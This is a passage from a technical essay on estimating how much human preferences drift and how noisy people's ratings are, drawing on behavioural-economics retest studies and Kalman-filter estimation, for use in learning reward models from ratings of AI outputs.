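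Studies of disagreement between people show a similar pattern, though they are only indirect evidence of how noisy one person's ratings are. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters judged pairs of PRISM replies and agreed with each other more when an AI rater had scored the two replies far apart.

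The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some of this variation in choices. If people's preferences stayed the same during the memory study, its agreement figures imply error rates of about 15 per cent for strong preferences and 29 per cent for slight ones. These correspond to differences in reward of 1.7 and 0.9, so a single noise scale could account for both.

With numerical ratings, the developer has to specify how the noise variance R differs between items. In the running example, a rating 2 points above the forecast raised the estimate by 0.19. Starting from the same uncertainty, the learner should raise it by 0.59 for an easy item with R = 0.25 and by 0.05 for a difficult item with R = 4.

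Raters also differ in how consistent they are, but measuring the differences takes many repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing raters some items twice and linking their pay to how often they agree with themselves. This assumes that a fully committed rater will seldom disagree with their earlier answers. The memory study suggests that this assumption may fail on close pairs, where linking pay to consistency would penalise careful raters for the items they happened to receive. It would also penalise anyone whose preference had really changed.

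Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to estimate an individual's error rate for choices. Someone whose true agreement is 68 per cent could easily score between 48 and 88 per cent on 20 repeats. Knowing a rater's age, education and politics helps little, since these predicted almost none of the variation in the study's theme-based measure. The theme of the request accounted for more than four times as much of that variation as the rater did, so a developer with few repeats may do better to estimate noise by type of item first.

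Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction. A reply that only repeats the user's message deserves a score near 1, so a careless rating can hardly be too low. If a person's considered score is 1 but they leave one rating in ten at 50, their average will be 5.9 however many ratings they give. A change in the interface or working conditions that raters share can also shift everyone's ratings at once. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, people who read the PRISM replies gave almost the same average score as the original participants, but people who listened to them scored them about 7 points higher. A developer who added speech to a chatbot could see its ratings rise by a similar amount, and a learner without data on the new feature would record the increase as drift.

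## What behavioural economics says about how stable preferences are

A new learner needs starting values for Q and R before it has enough repeated answers to estimate them. Today's chatbots are too new for anyone to have tracked one person's ratings of them over a decade, but economists and psychologists have asked the same people the same questions about risk, patience and trust over periods of up to 20 years. Their results give a rough idea of how fast basic preferences drift and how much noise there is in people's answers.

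Most of these studies report a retest correlation, the correlation across people between their answers on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones.

### Turning a retest correlation into Q and R

Suppose the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.6 when they answer again almost immediately and 0.5 after ten years. Preferences have no time to drift before the immediate repeat, so only noise keeps that correlation below 1. Noise therefore makes up 40 per cent of the variation in answers, and real differences between people make up the other 60 per cent. The ten-year correlation is five sixths of the immediate one, so the correlation for the part of the answers that isn't noise has fallen by one sixth over the ten years, from 1 to about 0.83.

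To get Q and R, we measure the answers in units that make their variance across people 1. If the average and spread stay the same, the expected squared difference between a person's two answers is 2(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. In the local-level model, this difference is 2R + hQ for answers h weeks apart. The immediate repeat gives 2R = 0.8, so R = 0.4. Over ten years, or 520 weeks, the squared difference rises from 0.8 to 1, so Q is 0.2/520, or about 0.0004 per week. The ratio Q/R is then about 0.001, a tenth of its value in the running example, so a learner that receives weekly ratings should have a time constant of 32 weeks instead of 10.

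This calculation spreads the drift evenly over the ten years. If all of it happened in the first year, Q/R during that year would be 0.0096, almost exactly the value in the running example. An estimate based only on a ten-year figure could therefore be off by a factor of ten for the period relevant to the learner.

A retest correlation also misses any change that people share. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) points out that people keep their ranking on intelligence tests for decades, even though lost sleep lowers their scores and reasoning declines with age. If everyone's answers fell by half a standard deviation over the ten years, the correlation would still be 0.5. But the expected squared difference would be 1.25 instead of 1, so the drift would be more than twice as large as the correlation implies.

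### Risk preferences over months and years

*Lost in State Space* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) measured risk aversion in a sample chosen to represent Danish adults, and repeated the task with many of them over 17 months. Risk aversion varied somewhat over time but showed no general tendency to rise or fall. That rules out a large shift in the average, but individuals could still have moved in opposite directions.

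*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) lists this study, with 97 participants, among 18 that retested people's risk preferences. In the studies with at least 100 participants, the correlations between test and retest range from 0.13 to 0.55. They are about as high for gaps of several years as for gaps of a few weeks, which suggests that noise lowers them more than drift does. Published correlations may be too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result or get it accepted.

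How stable risk preferences appear depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. Mata and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that measurements taken five years apart had a correlation of about 0.2 for choices between lotteries and about 0.5 for people's self-reported willingness to take risks. The self-report correlation hardly fell over ten years, although most of the long-run data came from a single German panel.

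Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, assembled a much larger collection, with 358 measures, 579,114 respondents and 74,264 retest correlations. They separated noise from change by fitting a curve to correlations at different gaps:

r(t) = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stability^t)),

where t is the gap in years. Reliability is the correlation at a gap of zero, so one minus the reliability is the share of noise. Change is the share of the reliable part that can alter over time, and stability is the fraction of that changeable part that carries over from one year to the next. With a reliability of 0.6, a change of 0.26 and a stability of 0.9, for example, the correlation is 0.58 after one year and 0.50 after ten, and it never falls below 0.44, whereas a random walk has no such floor.

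Their estimates of reliability differ sharply by type of measure.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Lowest and highest by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 |
| Reported frequency | Number of drinks in the past week | 0.60 | Ethical behaviour 0.18, smoking 0.91 |
| Choice tasks | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 |

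Noise therefore makes up about 39 per cent of the variation in self-described willingness and 75 per cent in choice tasks. Measures that combined several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. The other two parameters, which describe how much of the reliable part changes and how quickly, were similar for all types of measure.

The difference in reliability explains most of the gap that Mata and colleagues found. Dividing their five-year correlations by these reliabilities gives 0.2/0.25 = 0.80 for lottery choices and 0.5/0.61 = 0.82 for self-reports. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, but the reliable part of each measure seems to be about equally stable. Lottery choices look less stable because they are noisier, so a learner that used them should have a larger R but not a larger Q.

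Drift also depends on age. Retest correlations for self-described willingness to take risks, and for smoking, drinking and drug use, were highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. The time between surveys explained only 7 per cent of the variation in correlations, while the panel the data came from explained 19 per cent. The correlations may therefore depend more on how a survey team collects the answers than on how long it waits between surveys.

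### Estimating persistence without the noise

*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018), a Melbourne Institute working paper, estimates Q and R directly. It adds one term to the local-level model, a persistence parameter α that multiplies last year's preference. If α is 1, every change is permanent, as in a random walk, and if α is below 1, the preference gradually returns to a usual level.

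The data came from a yearly survey of Dutch households. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements about financial risk and ten about planning for the future. Salamanca added up the scores on the first set to get an index of risk aversion, and on the second to get an index of patience. The samples contained 2,964 people for risk aversion and 1,473 for patience.

Comparing each year's risk aversion with the previous year's gives a persistence of 0.70, which would leave only 17 per cent of an initial difference between two people after five years. But noise in the previous year's answer lowers this estimate. To correct for this, Salamanca predicted the previous year's answer from the one a year earlier and used the prediction in its place. Since errors in different years are independent, the prediction contains none of the previous year's error. Estimated persistence then rises to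 0.966 for risk aversion and 0.985 for patience, and 84 per cent of a difference in risk aversion would remain after five years.

With each index scaled to a variance of 1, the measurement-noise variance was 0.295 for risk aversion and 0.358 for patience. The yearly process-noise variance was 0.048 for risk aversion and almost zero for patience.

Salamanca concludes in the abstract that patience is stable and risk aversion is not, because a standard test rejects α = 1 only for risk aversion. That test can mislead when α is close to 1, and two more suitable tests later in the paper mostly reject stability for both. Defining stability as α = 1 is also a problem, because such a preference still drifts whenever Q is above zero, and its changes never fade. Salamanca acknowledges this but keeps the definition because the estimated shocks are small. A developer who wants to know about drift should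 look at Q rather than α.

The paper also includes a version of the gap test. For both patience and risk aversion, the variance of the difference between a person's two answers rose with the number of years between them. In the local-level model, such a rise is evidence of drift, so it is hard to reconcile with a Q of zero for patience. When Salamanca repeated the analysis on groups of people with equally long records, the yearly Q for patience ranged from 0 to 0.37. The evidence that patience does not drift is therefore weak.

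In a further check, Salamanca split each index into two halves, both measured on the same day, and used one half to correct for noise in the other. The estimated Q for risk aversion was 0.196, four times the original figure. Salamanca suggests that mood or the weather shifted both halves together, which is the same problem that day-long moods cause in the gap test.

### Starting values for a learner

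The table gives these results in the units of the running example, assuming one answer a week. The rows for self-reports and lottery choices combine the five-year correlations from Mata and colleagues with the reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues.

| Evidence | R | Q per year | Q/R per week | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation falling from 0.6 to 0.5 in ten years (illustration) | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 32 weeks |
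| Self-described willingness to take risks | 0.39 | 0.044 | 0.0022 | 21 weeks |
| Lottery choices | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 44 weeks |
| Dutch risk-aversion index (Salamanca) | 0.30 | 0.048 | 0.0031 | 18 weeks |
| Running example | 1 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 10 weeks |

Two different methods give almost the same yearly drift for stated attitudes to risk, 0.044 and 0.048. A starting value of 0.002 for Q/R is within a factor of four of all three empirical rows, so if one of them is right, using 0.002 instead raises the error variance by about 30 per cent at most. Salamanca's estimates for smaller groups are consistent with faster drift, with weekly ratios for risk aversion from 0 to 0.017. The running example's ratio is within that range but above the main estimates.

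All of these values rest on the assumption that each person has a slowly drifting preference, observed with independent errors. Researchers disagree about whether this is true. People may have stable tastes that surveys and experiments measure badly. They may have tastes that lead to different answers in different circumstances. Or they may have no stored preference on many questions, and work out an answer only when someone asks.

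### Evidence for stable tastes, badly measured

If noise is the main problem, correlations between people's earlier and later answers should be low however much time separates them, and life events should do little to predict whose answers change. The second prediction held in one of the largest studies of patience to pay people according to their choices. Meier and Sprenger (2015, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*) recruited people at a free tax-preparation centre in Boston. Each participant made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount, from $14 to $49, sooner. One participant in ten was paid for one of their choices. The researchers ran the same experiment in 2007 and 2008, and 203 people gave usable answers in both years.

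Average patience hardly changed between the two years. Individuals made the same choice 73 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. Tax records gave accurate figures for changes in income, unemployment and number of dependants, but these and other personal characteristics explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in how people's answers changed.

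Meier and Sprenger then simulated people whose preferences never changed, to find out how high the correlation should be. With the error rate they had estimated from their own data, the simulated correlation was only 0.09, far below the real one. It was this low because their model assumed that everyone had the same preferences. About 23 per cent of participants never chose to wait and 16 per cent always did, and under that assumption such differences could only be treated as error. A developer who fits one reward function to everybody's answers also treats differences between people as error.

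With a lower error rate, closer to those in other studies, the simulated correlation was 0.45, almost the same as the real one. So stable preferences could have produced the observed correlation, but the match depends on an error rate that the researchers set. However, more than 99 per cent of simulated people gave contradictory answers within a list, such as taking $44 now but turning down $47, while only 14 per cent of real participants did. Real people seem to decide on a cut-off and apply it down the list, so their errors on neighbouring questions are not independent, and a learner gets much less information from 22 such answers than it would from 22 independent ones.

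Chuang and Schechter followed households in rural Paraguay from 2002 to 2010. They asked people how many of their fellow villagers they trusted and had them play games with real money. Answers to the trust questions were fairly stable, and the correlation over eight years was no lower than over shorter periods, which suggests that the changes in answers were noise rather than drift. Answers were more stable when the questions named a specific group, such as close neighbours, than when they asked about people in the world.

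Choices in the risk games showed almost no correlation over time. Many participants probably did not understand the games. In 2007, 19 per cent chose a certain 50,000 guaraníes over an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the gamble could not leave them worse off. In 2009, 27 per cent did. If equally many were confused but chose the gamble by chance, 38 per cent misunderstood the question in 2007 and 54 per cent in 2009. Removing those who had chosen the worse option did not raise the correlations, so confusion about this one choice cannot fully explain why they were low. The typical participant had five years of schooling, and correlations may be higher among people with more.

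Averaging answers to many questions also suggests that preferences have a stable core. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them six months later. The general factor they extracted, mainly from the self-reports, was highly reliable over the six months, while single tasks were much noisier.

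Short-term retests are consistent with this account when participants understand the task. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, retested Dutch students after 5 to 10 weeks and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 for patience and 0.36 to 0.68 for risk. Given the meta-analysis, these are no lower than would be expected from noise alone.

### Evidence that answers depend on circumstances

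The same taste can lead to different choices when a person's situation changes. Suppose someone judges a gamble by the geometric mean of the amounts of money they could end up with, a standard way of modelling a moderate dislike of risk. They can take 50 for certain or toss a coin for 20 or 100. If they already have 10, the certain option leaves them with 60 and the gamble is worth √(30 × 110), or 57, so they take the 50. If they already have 100, the certain option leaves them with 150 and the gamble is worth √(120 × 200), or 155, so they toss the coin. Their attitude to risk has not changed, but a learner that did not account for how much money they already had would record a change of preference.

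The Danish study found evidence of this kind, since risk attitudes seemed to depend on personal finances. A study in Chuang and Schechter's review questioned people in Mali every week and found that they became more patient after their income or savings rose and less patient after a setback. Another study in the review shows how to check whether a taste has really changed, by comparing different kinds of reward. Low-income Americans were more impatient about money just before payday than just after it, but no more impatient about other rewards. They were probably short of cash rather than less willing to wait in general.

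Inflation can have a similar effect. An American survey from the mid-1970s found that people demanded more money to wait when prices were rising quickly. Salamanca notes that such answers probably reflect the interest rates people face more than their patience.

Evidence on whether economic crises change preferences is mixed. Two studies in the review found that people became less willing to take risks in the recession after 2008, and one found that they became more selfish. Italian investors as a group grew more cautious after the financial crisis, but changes in their individual circumstances did not explain how cautious each one was. A retest correlation would not detect this kind of shared shift. A developer might allow for it by raising Q for everybody for a few weeks after a major event. Other studies found that changes in income, employment and health had no effect on attitudes to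 risk, and in Paraguay illness, theft and drops in income had no consistent effect on people's answers.

Findings on natural disasters are even less consistent. Chuang and Schechter list five studies in which people became more risk-averse, six in which they became less risk-averse, and two with no effect or no consistent effect. Researchers usually have no measurements from before the disaster, and the victims may already have differed from the people who were spared. Some effects seem to last. Salamanca cites a study that found persistent changes in risk preferences after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and another that linked people's willingness to take financial risks to the stock-market returns they had lived through.

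An apparent change in preference can be a change in belief. In the 2002 trust game in Paraguay, one man gave all his money to an anonymous partner and got nothing back. Five years later he told one of the researchers that he had learned his lesson. He had new information about his neighbours, but may have been as willing as before to help someone who would return the favour.

A reward learner can address this by recording the circumstances in which feedback is given. Someone with a deadline may want short answers on weekdays and long ones at the weekend. If the learner's data include the day, it can fit a separate reward to each situation, each with a low Q. Otherwise it will either shift its estimate back and forth every week or settle on an average length that suits neither situation.

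### Evidence that there may be no stored preference

People also change their answers within minutes, before their tastes or finances have had time to change. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; final version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one choice picked at random. In one part of the experiment, each question came up three times with other questions in between, and participants did not know about the repeats. In another, the same question came up three times in a row, and participants were told so in the instructions.

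When the same question was repeated at spread-out intervals, 90 per cent of participants changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71 per cent still did, though they could hardly have forgotten the question. Of those who had switched, 79 per cent said they had done it on purpose, often to hedge. In some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to let a coin flip decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

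Nearly all the switching happened on what the researchers call hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. A later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), reports that essentially nobody switched on the other questions. The calculated difference in value between the lotteries did little to predict switching, so hard questions were not simply those where the two values were similar. The Bradley-Terry model ties the chance of a reversal entirely to the difference in reward, so it would miss part of this pattern. A developer could add a separate measure of difficulty, such as how long people take to answer.

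The researchers conclude that most people switched because they wanted a mixture, though they acknowledge that this assumes a person's tastes stay the same from one consecutive question to the next. The explanations that participants gave afterwards are weaker evidence than the switching itself, since experiments on choice blindness have found that people will also justify choices they never made. People also switched on questions that didn't involve lotteries. In short follow-up experiments that asked one question three times, 34 per cent switched when choosing between amounts of money at different dates, and 42 per cent when dividing money between people. With stakes ten times higher, half still switched on a lottery question. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that the tendency to mix answers is itself a stable trait that carries over from one kind of task to another.

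The filter treats deliberate mixing as measurement noise, and averaging the answers correctly shows that the person has no strong preference for either option. But deliberate mixing makes it harder to estimate R from immediate repeats. If people know that a question is a repeat, some will vary their answers on purpose, and the estimate of R will be too high for ordinary feedback.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

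The examples so far asked people the same question each time, but changing a question's form can reverse their answers in a predictable direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic described the best-known case in 1971. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. The opposite pattern was much rarer.

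Random error can produce reversals, and even more in one direction than the other if people make more mistakes when pricing than when choosing. But it can do so only within limits. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer the safer bet, c the error rate in choosing and d the error rate in pricing. Then

share reversing in the common direction − share reversing in the rare direction = (2p − 1)(d − c).

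Suppose 45 people in 100 choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and 5 do the opposite, so half of the 100 reverse. Independent errors can produce that many reversals only if people choose or price completely at random. For the first kind of reversal to be 40 points more common than the second, the pricing would have to be random, and 90 people in 100 would have to choose the safer bet. If only 60 do, independent errors cannot explain the reversals. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed most reversals to people overpricing the long shot.

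Wording can have an equally large effect. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. In one group, 72 per cent chose a programme described as saving 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22 per cent of a different group chose the same programme when the description was that 400 people would die.

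A learner would record either effect as drift, as it would a change of interface. A developer who has to replace comparisons with numerical ratings, or rewrite the instructions, can estimate the resulting shift in answers by asking some of the questions both ways during the changeover.

The meta-analysis provides a broader test of whether noise alone explains the differences between methods. If two measures reflected the same preference with independent errors, their correlation would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For self-described willingness and choice tasks, that is √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, but Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15. Self-described willingness and reported frequency are both fairly reliable, so their correlation could be as high as 0.60, but it was 0.06. Many of these pairs compared different areas of life, such as attitudes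 to investing and how often people drink, which lowers the average. But the reliability of the measures explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in how well they agreed. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-described willingness and choice tasks in a single group who completed both.

One interpretation is that people work out their preferences when asked, and that each format leads them to consider different things. Another is that the measures reflect different but real preferences. How often someone drives fast depends on whether they own a car, and heavy smoking may have more to do with addiction than with a taste for risk. The high reliability of some frequency measures, such as 0.91 for smoking, is hard to explain if people have no lasting dispositions. The first interpretation explains answers to unfamiliar, difficult questions better than it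 explains habits.

In either case, a developer should not treat ratings and behaviour as noisy measurements of a single underlying preference. A user may say for years that they like detailed answers, and for just as long read only the first paragraph. A learner that averaged the two would produce an estimate that matches neither what the user says nor what they do.

Hoeffler and Ariely argued in 1999 that the preferences people construct become settled with experience, especially when people have to make choices and put effort into them. If so, Q should start high for someone new to a task and fall as they gain practice. In the running example, a developer might use Q = 0.25 for the first few weeks and 0.01 after that. The learner would then soon give little weight to answers from before the person had formed a view.

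### Applying the results to ratings of AI outputs

The noise shares above do not carry over directly, because reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how carefully they answer. If ratings on two tasks both have R = 1, but people's true preferences have a variance of 1.5 on one task and 0.25 on the other, the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Low reliability for a chatbot rating could just mean that most people like the same replies, so a developer should estimate R from repeated ratings of the actual outputs.

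Drift estimates are easier to apply to other settings as a share of the true variance between people. The yearly Q was about 7 per cent of that variance for self-described willingness and for the Dutch index, and 8 per cent for lottery choices. With R = 1, a true variance of 1.5 and drift of 7 per cent a year, Q would be 0.002 per week. At the same rate of drift, the running example's Q of 0.01 would require a true variance of about 7.

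For opinions of AI, an estimate of 7 per cent drift a year is more likely to be too low than too high. An attitude to risk is a broad disposition that people have had since childhood or adolescence, whereas their taste in chatbot replies may be only a few months old and may change whenever a new model raises their expectations. The panels also tend to lose the people whose lives change most. Chuang and Schechter expected the people they could still find after several years to be the most stable, and the returning participants in Boston were older and better off than the rest.

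Chatbot ratings could be more or less noisy than these measures. Lottery questions are abstract and involve arithmetic, which confuses some participants, whereas a chatbot user can usually tell whether a reply answered the question. Participants who will receive the result of one randomly chosen answer also have a reason to hedge that unpaid raters lack. However, the Dutch index adds up answers to six statements, which averages out some of the noise, while a chatbot rating is usually a single number. If the errors in the six answers were independent, noise would make up about 71 per cent of the variation in one answer, compared with 30 per cent in the index. The true figure is probably lower, because a passing mood affects all six answers and does not average out.

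## Estimating how much preferences drift

Survey panels give a learner rough starting values for Q and R. As ratings accumulate, a developer can estimate both from the ratings. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of Q and R that make the observed ratings most probable. It works well when records are long or drift is fast, but when records are short and drift is slow, its estimate of drift is often zero.

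### Maximum likelihood, step by step

The Kalman filter produces a forecast of each rating and a variance for the forecast error. Maximum likelihood uses both.

1. Choose trial values of Q and R.
2. Run the filter through the person's ratings. For each one, record the forecast error v and its expected variance, F = P + R.
3. Score each rating as −½[ln(2πF) + v²/F], which is the logarithm of its probability density under the model, and add up the scores.
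4. Repeat with other trial values, and keep the pair with the highest total.

A forecast loses points for missing and for having a large variance. Suppose the forecast is 6, the rating is 8 and R = 1. With Q = 0.01, the forecast variance F is 1.105 and the score is −2.78. With Q = 0.25, F is 1.64 and the score is −2.39, so a miss this large favours faster drift. If the rating had been 6.5, the scores would have been −1.08 and −1.24, which favours slower drift.

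The gain depends only on the ratio q = Q/R, so the developer has to search over only one number. For each trial ratio, the developer runs the filter once with R set to 1 and averages v²/F over all the ratings after the first. That average is the best value of R for that ratio, and multiplying it by q gives Q. A computer can try a few hundred ratios in moments. When the feedback consists of choices instead of ratings, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked.

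A model with several drifting weights requires searching over several numbers at once. Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, warn that such searches depend on where they start and can stop at a combination that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Running the search from several starting points reduces that risk.

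### When the ratings can separate drift from noise

Q and R are identifiable if no other pair of values would produce ratings with the same statistical pattern. They are identifiable in the weekly example. The change from one week's rating to the next has variance 2R + Q, as in the gap test, and two consecutive changes have covariance −R. The covariance gives R, and adding twice the covariance to the variance gives Q. With the example's values, Q = 2.01 − 2 = 0.01, so although Q is identifiable, it is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

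When several weights drift, the ratings may not determine a unique drift variance for each one. Suppose a person's ratings depend on accuracy and brevity, and every reply they see scores twice as high for accuracy as for brevity. A drift variance of 0.01 in the accuracy weight alone produces the same variation in ratings as a drift variance of 0.04 in the brevity weight alone. More ratings would help only if the replies varied the two qualities separately. Lee and colleagues prove a related result for tracking drones. If the sensors measure only position, the data cannot determine an unrestricted table of process-noise variances and covariances, even when the equations of motion are known. The data can determine a table with fewer free numbers that is tied to the physics of motion. In their tests on recorded flights, the tracker with this restricted table gave nearly correct error bars, while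 the error bars from a more flexible tracker became too narrow.

Slow drift makes the problem worse. In *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, Stock and Watson (1998) point out that when several coefficients drift slowly, the data cannot reliably show how the drift divides among them. They fix the proportions in advance and estimate only the total amount of drift. A developer could do the same by assuming, for example, that every preference weight drifts at the same rate relative to its typical size.

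Unrecorded outside influences can also make Q and R impossible to separate. For example, a provider might update a chatbot without telling the people who analyse its ratings, and each update could shift the ratings by an unknown amount. *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that estimates Q and R from the correlations between forecast errors. It proves that the method has no unique solution when arbitrary unknown inputs affect the system, even if one of the two variances is known. The proof covers only that method, and the paper leaves open whether others could do better. Logging model versions and interface changes avoids the problem by making those inputs known.

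### Why the estimate of drift is often zero

Even when Q is identifiable, its estimate is often exactly zero although the preference drifts. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem. It can happen when a person's ratings, by chance, return to their average slightly faster than they would with no drift. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide to reproducing Stock and Watson's results in the company's software, notes that the likelihood can then reach its maximum at a negative variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the search stops at zero.

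Stock and Watson measured how often this happens. They describe each case by the length of the record multiplied by √(Q/R). In the weekly example √(Q/R) is 0.1, so 50 ratings give a value of 5 and 100 ratings give 10. They tested two versions of maximum likelihood. One estimates the preference at the start of the record along with Q and R. The other treats that starting preference as random with a very large variance, so that almost any starting point is possible. The last column covers the median-unbiased estimator, an alternative they developed.

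| Weekly ratings | Stock and Watson's value | Zero if the start is estimated | Zero if the start is random | Zero with the median-unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no drift | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Stock and Watson simulated these large-sample figures with 500 observations per series, so the figures are only approximate for 50 or 100 ratings. They also apply only at the running example's rate of drift. At the slower rate that the survey panels suggest, Q/R = 0.002, 100 weekly ratings correspond to a value of about 4.5. The two likelihood versions would then return zero roughly 69 and 38 per cent of the time.

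The version that estimates the starting preference does worse because it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 when calculating a variance is the same kind of mistake. The version with a random start is also biased. With 50 ratings, 64 per cent of its estimates fall below the true value, compared with 77 per cent for the other version, whose median estimate is zero. Software may use either version, so developers should check which one theirs uses.

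An estimate of zero drift is therefore weak evidence that a preference is stable. With 50 ratings and a random start, this estimate occurs 66 per cent of the time without drift and 35 per cent of the time with it, so seeing it less than doubles the odds that the person's preference is fixed. A learner that accepts the estimate will nevertheless give all the ratings equal weight, however old they are.

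### Median-unbiased estimation

Stock and Watson's alternative uses a test for whether the average of a series has changed. The test statistic tends to be larger when there is more drift. Stock and Watson simulated many series at each rate of drift and recorded the median statistic. To estimate drift in real data, a developer runs the test and looks up the rate of drift whose median matches the result. The estimate is then too high about as often as it is too low.

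One test splits the ratings at some date, compares the averages before and after it, and divides the squared difference by its estimated variance. It repeats this for every date in the middle 70 per cent of the record and keeps the largest result. If 100 weekly ratings give a largest result of 5.0, Stock and Watson's table converts it to 4.18. Dividing that by 100, the number of ratings, gives a typical weekly move of 0.042 times the typical rating error, so Q is about 0.0017 when R = 1. A largest result of 11.8 would give Q = 0.01. If the largest result is below 3.2, its median when there is no drift, the estimate of Q is zero.

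The method therefore returns zero for half of all people whose preferences never change, and a positive number for the other half. It reduces pile-up without removing it, and it becomes inefficient when the evidence of drift is strong. Stock and Watson compared how many observations each method needs for the same chance of estimating the typical move to within 50 per cent of its true size. At a value of 5, the test based on the largest break and likelihood with a random start need about the same number. At 10, likelihood needs 74 per cent as many, and at 20 it needs 40 per cent. The method is most useful for records like 50 weekly ratings, where a stability test is inconclusive.

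The table's values assume a single series with many observations. Estima re-estimated the table and found quite different values for the largest-break test at low rates of drift. A developer can avoid relying on either version by building a new table from simulated ratings that have the same number of weeks and gaps as the real record.

Stock and Watson applied their method to 195 quarters of growth in US output per person, from 1947 to 1995, to see whether the underlying growth rate had slowed. Likelihood estimation gave zero drift when the trend's starting value was estimated, meaning a constant trend of 1.8 per cent a year. When the starting value was treated as random, the trend typically moved by 0.04 percentage points a quarter and fell by about 0.2 points between the 1950s and the early 1990s. Six median-unbiased estimates of the drift ranged from 0 to 0.13 points a quarter. The largest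 implies that trend growth fell from 2.25 to 1.36 per cent, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.62 points a quarter.

None of the six tests rejected a constant trend, even at the 10 per cent level. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, compared the fit of the two likelihood results with a random start. Removing drift lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.10, so the model fits the data almost equally well with or without it. When Buncic repeated the analysis with revised output figures for the same years, both likelihood versions and all four tests he tried gave zero drift. A rater would need nearly four years to produce 195 weekly ratings, and that record could leave a developer equally uncertain about whether the rater's preferences had drifted.

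### Spurious drift in the natural rate of interest

Avoiding false zeros can lead to the opposite mistake. The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted rate at which an economy produces at its normal level and inflation stays steady. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from output, inflation and interest rates with a Kalman filter. In an influential 2017 model, Holston, Laubach and Williams treat the natural rate as the sum of trend growth and an "other factor" that follows a random walk. They used the median-unbiased method to set how fast this other factor drifts, because they expected maximum likelihood estimates to pile up at zero.

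Buncic found two errors in how they had applied it. An intermediate version of their model left out a restriction that links growth to interest rates and added terms absent from the full model. They also re-estimated the model's other coefficients at every possible break date, whereas Stock and Watson's table assumes a test on one series constructed in advance. Together, the errors made three of the test results four to five times as large as with the coefficients held fixed.

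To measure the effect, Buncic simulated 1,000 data sets from the model with the other factor removed, so that the factor's true drift was zero. The 2017 procedure gave an average drift ratio of 0.0288, and 45.7 per cent of the estimates exceeded the 0.030 it had found in the real US data. When he put drift back into the simulation at the published rate, the average rose only to 0.0307, and 49 per cent of the estimates exceeded 0.030.

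Even a correct median-unbiased estimator gives a drift estimate above zero in half of all data sets that have no drift. But if the procedure had matched the table, only about 5 to 13 per cent of the drift-free simulations should have produced results as large as the real one. After correcting both errors, Buncic obtained a ratio of less than 0.001. The maximum likelihood estimate of the other factor's drift was zero. In a 2022 revision of *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, he reports that the correction lowers the US ratio from 0.040 to a statistically insignificant 0.013 and raises estimates of the natural rate by up to one percentage point. A version of the critique appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2024.

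Holston, Laubach and Williams have since revised their model in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19* (2023), which lists two of Buncic's papers in its references. They say they made minor technical adjustments to align the assumptions used at different stages of the estimation. Their new drift ratio for the United States is 0.020, half the 0.040 that Buncic had criticised but still above his corrected figure. The samples and other parts of the model also changed, so the fall does not measure the effect of the critique. It also does not show how much of the remaining drift is real. They estimate that the US natural rate was 0.8 per cent in the first half of 2023, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

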